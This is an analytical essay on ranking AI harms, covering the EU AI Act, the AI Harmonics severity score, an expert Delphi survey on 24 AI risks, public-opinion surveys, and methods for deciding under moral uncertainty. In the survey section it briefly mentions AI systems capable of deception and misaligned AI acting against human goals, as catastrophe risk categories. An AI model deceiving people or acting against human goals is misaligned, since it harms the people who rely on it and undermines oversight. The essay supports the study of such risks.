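The AI Act also bans some uses of AI, such as systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort her behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Public bodies that use certain high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Duties like these don't depend on the total harm across people, so one victim is enough to establish a violation, however many other users are satisfied.

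This approach has more in common with Scanlon's individual complaints than with any of the three rules. An assessor can use it to judge that a system is unacceptable, but not to decide which of two violations to deal with first when she has the staff for only one. European law also allows governments to limit most rights if the limit is proportionate to a legitimate aim, so someone still has to weigh other people's interests against the right.

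### AI Harmonics and the order of groups

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks kinds of harm using records of real incidents. Its data are 816 expert annotations from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. The annotations record who suffered each harm and what kind it was. The paper then ranks nine groups of people by severity, from artists and content creators at 1, the lowest, to the general public at 9. Vulnerable groups are at 7 and government is at 8.

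The score for a kind of harm runs from 0 to 1, and Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concentrated severe harm is. With nine groups, their formula works out to

(average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harms score highest, at 0.85, because the groups that suffer them have an average rank of about 8.2. Physical harms score 0.73. Financial and business harms score lowest, at 0.51, with an average rank of about 5.1.

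The formula gives a higher score when more of the harm falls on groups near the top of the list, so it does not really measure concentration. If artists suffered every physical harm, the harm could not be more concentrated, but the score would be only 0.06. The number of incidents makes no difference, because the formula uses each group's share of the annotations. If every group suffered ten times as many physical harms, the score would still be 0.73. Severity makes no difference either, since a bruise and a death both count as one physical harm to the victim's group.

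A utilitarian cannot use this ranking because it leaves out the number of victims and the size of their losses. A Rawlsian would object to the order of the groups, because the general public is not worse off than vulnerable people. Vei and colleagues call the order illustrative and invite users to choose their own. When they randomly swapped neighboring groups up to five times, the ranking of harms barely changed. But across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harms ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so whoever chooses the order has a lot of control over the result.

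### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

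For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if governments and organizations added no new safeguards. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, two of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
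| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The next table lists the five risks with the highest average level, ordered by their chance of catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception or weapons design, whether by misuse, misalignment or accident.

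| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The top five risks are nearly tied on average level, but dangerous capabilities have a much higher chance of catastrophe than false information. Even the confidence intervals for those two overlap slightly, so the order is uncertain. Ranking all 24 risks by chance of catastrophe would also change the top five. Misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against human goals, would move ahead of false information because the experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%.

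The averages hide these differences because the levels are so far apart. Suppose level 4 stands for 10,000 deaths and level 5 for 10 million. A certain loss of 10,000 lives scores 4. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths, with negligible harm (level 1) otherwise, scores 1.004, although the expected number of deaths is practically the same. When each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, averaging the levels is like averaging the logarithm of the harm, so going from 10 deaths to 10,000 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 10 million. An assessor who ranks risks by average level is therefore strongly catastrophe-accepting, probably unintentionally.

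If risks are ranked by expected deaths instead, using the same stand-in figures, the ranking follows the chance of catastrophe, because level 5 outweighs everything below it. Dangerous capabilities are then about 1.7 times as bad as false information, although their average levels differ by less than 2%. This assumes that the two catastrophes would be equally large, but level 5 starts at a million deaths and includes extinction, so one 10% risk of catastrophe could be thousands of times as bad as another.

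### How the scale trades one kind of harm for another

The scale also implies a dollar value for each life, because it places deaths and dollar losses on the same levels. Level 4 begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. Level 5 begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. At the $10 million per death that US agencies use, a $100 billion loss is as bad as 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the Level 5 threshold for deaths.

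Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they put at the same level as a million deaths, might be closer to 100 million deaths. After a pilot test, they also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion does not fit any level.

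Different kinds of harm do not add up on this scale. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online display of the results, experts had to use the highest level that applied. So a cyberattack that killed 50 people and cost $50 million is at level 3, the same as one that killed 50 people and caused no financial loss.

These choices affect how much the headline results mean. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a 10% chance over five years would be "intolerable" under most risk-governance frameworks. But the guidelines Saeri and colleagues cite for this are for dams, where the main worry is loss of life, whereas in the AI study a financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

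The experts' probabilities are uncertain too. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher chances than good generalist forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though the tournaments used stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

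### From expected harm to priorities

A government deciding what to do needs to know how large each risk is and how much it can reduce it. The experts also estimated the risks assuming that governments and organizations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about as much, to 12%. Weapons and cyberattacks also fell to 12%, and power centralization to 11%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%. A utilitarian would start with the largest reduction per dollar, but the study did not ask about costs, and each expert may have imagined different precautions.

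A Rawlsian has less to work with. The experts rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable of seven kinds of actor, and providers of computing infrastructure as among the least. They also rated 14 industries. "AI users" includes both the pensioner and the investor from the earlier examples, however, and vulnerability here means how exposed people are and how much a harm would hurt them. It does not show how well off they would be afterwards. For each risk, a Rawlsian assessor would need to know:

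- who the likely victims are, in much narrower groups than users or industries
- how well off they are now, and how well off the harm would leave them
- how many of them would end up below some stated level
- whether the same people are also likely to suffer the other harms

The study also leaves open whose harms count. Its scale does not cover harm to AI systems, and several experts were unsure how to rate risks to AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of the main figures and warned against taking the low scores as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

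### Why concern is not a weight

The same experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in these picks but twentieth by average level of harm. People's concerns evidently include things a severity scale leaves out. Assessors who want public support might be tempted to use those concerns as weights.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants first read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, or they read nothing. In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms but about equal in impact if they happened. Reading about existential risks made people think AI was more capable of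 causing them, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms.

The equal impact ratings are weak evidence about weights because participants rated impact on a scale from 1 to 10. Someone who gives widespread job losses an 8 can give extinction no more than a 10, even if she thinks extinction is a million times worse.

Other surveys are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's results, though they seem to point in a different direction. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Respondents could agree that this should be a priority alongside others without having to give up anything for it.

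The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) asked 1,000 Americans in June 2023 to compare pairs of statements about making AI safe and pick the one they preferred from each. Project staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the rest. The highest-scoring statement, at 67, was that people should understand AI fully and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation scored 66. On average, statements about oversight, understanding and governance scored higher than those about any particular risk.

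These scores come from how often a statement won, so they do not measure how strongly people preferred it. A statement that everyone likes slightly better than the alternatives would beat one that half the participants consider vital. And regulation is a way to prevent harm, so its popularity does not show how many scams are as bad as one death.

A weight sets how much a loss to one person counts against a loss to another. Public concern about a harm also depends on how likely people think it is, how often they hear about it and whether they expect to suffer it themselves. An assessor who multiplies a harm's probability by public concern about it therefore counts probability twice. She would learn more by telling people how likely each harm is, how many victims it would have and how well off they are, and then asking which harm they would prevent, as the surveys on catastrophe aversion did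 with deaths.

### Reporting a ranking under several rules

An assessor who cannot defend a single rule can report the recommendations that follow from several. Suppose a city of 1 million people can remove one of three AI risks. Each person faces at most one of them, and everyone who faces none has a well-being of at least 15.

| Risk | Chance this year | Victims | Well-being before | Well-being after |
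|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | 80 | 0 |
| Fraud | Certain | 20,000 | 60 | 59 |
| Wrongly refused benefits | Certain | 1,000 | 15 | 5 |

The rules disagree about which risk to remove. The figures in brackets are the expected losses that removing it would prevent.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (utilitarian) | Epidemic (40,000) | Fraud (20,000) | Refusals (10,000) |
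| Sum of square roots in each outcome (prioritarian) | Epidemic (4,472) | Refusals (1,637) | Fraud (1,296) |
| Leximin on people's prospects | Refusals | Fraud | Epidemic |
| Lowest well-being in each outcome, averaged | Refusals | Epidemic | Fraud |
| Only events with at least 1,000 deaths | Epidemic | Not ranked | Not ranked |

Under leximin, the epidemic comes last because each of its possible victims still has a prospect of 79.92. A reader who saw only the first row would not know that the refusals leave people far worse off than the frauds do. The report could include a short statement with the table explaining the choices behind it.

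| What to state | Example for the city |
|---|---|
| Who counts | Residents alive now, but no future people or AI systems |
| What counts as a harm | A fall in well-being compared with a year without the incident |
| Chances, with a range | Epidemic: 1 in 1,000, with reviewers' estimates from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 300 |
| Victims | Their number, their well-being before and after, and any overlap between risks |
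| Rules | The sum, leximin on prospects and a prioritarian sum with γ from 0 to 0.5 |
| Discount rate | None, because all the harms occur within a year |
| What would change the ranking | Refusals pass fraud when γ exceeds about 0.38. Under the sum, fraud passes the epidemic if the epidemic's chance is below 1 in 2,000. |

The last row is the most useful because it lets readers see which disagreements matter. Two officials who prefer γ at 0.1 and 0.3 don't need to resolve their disagreement, since the ranking is the same at both values, but they would need better evidence if they disagreed about whether the epidemic's chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000. Analysts who work in dollars would also state their distributional weights here.

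Economists who estimate climate damage already report in a similar way. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120, $190 or $340, using discount rates for money of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%. Germany's environment agency published two figures for emissions in the same year, €195 with a pure discount rate of 1% and €680 with a rate of zero. The zero rate gives later people the same weight as people today, which more than triples the estimate.

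The drawback is that an official can quote whichever ranking suits her. As with γ, the assessor should therefore choose the rules before seeing the results, and say which one she would follow.

### When the rules disagree

The city still has to decide. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what matters rather than what will happen, have proposed several ways to do so.

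Dominance is the least controversial approach. If one option is at least as good as another under every rule the government takes seriously, and better under at least one, the government should prefer it. But dominance rarely settles a real dispute. In the city's case it eliminates nothing, since each risk ranks above each of the others under some rule. It would help more with a narrower choice, such as between two equally costly fraud programs, one of which protects more people at every level of well-being.

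William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a more ambitious method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), for cases where the theories can be compared. The government decides how likely each rule is to be right, multiplies each option's score under a rule by that likelihood, and chooses the option with the highest total, called its expected choiceworthiness. The rules' scores must be on a common scale. Suppose the city gives the sum a 60% chance of being right and the sum of square roots 40%. With the scores in the table, fraud gets about 12,500 and refusals about 6,700. Multiplying all the square-root scores by 100 would not change any ranking under that rule, but fraud would then get about 63,800 and refusals about 71,500. The epidemic would come first either way, but the choice of scale would determine whether fraud or refusals came second.

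Rescaling every rule's scores to the same range, such as 0 for the worst option and 1 for the best, avoids arbitrary units. But it assumes that every rule has equally much at stake, which is hard to believe if one counts only people alive now and another counts billions of future people. Without rescaling, a rule with very large numbers can determine the result even if the government thinks it has only a 1% chance of being right. Leximin cannot be included without changes because it has no numerical score.

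Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explore bargaining as an alternative. The government imagines a delegate for each rule, gives more influence to delegates whose rules seem more likely to be right, and looks for a deal they would accept. One standard solution chooses the deal with the highest product of the delegates' gains, so doubling the units in which one rule measures value doesn't change which deal is chosen.

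Suppose a utilitarian delegate and a Rawlsian one have equal influence and must divide the city's budget between the epidemic and the refusals. Each program's benefit is proportional to its share of the money, and the Rawlsian judges the result by the lowest prospect. If the city would fund neither program without an agreement, the epidemic program gets one-third of the budget. The utilitarian concedes this much because she would gain something even if all the money went to the refusals, while the Rawlsian would gain nothing from the epidemic program. If a coin toss between the delegates would settle a disagreement instead, the budget splits evenly. The split therefore depends on what would happen without a deal, which the government has to make up because the negotiation is imaginary.
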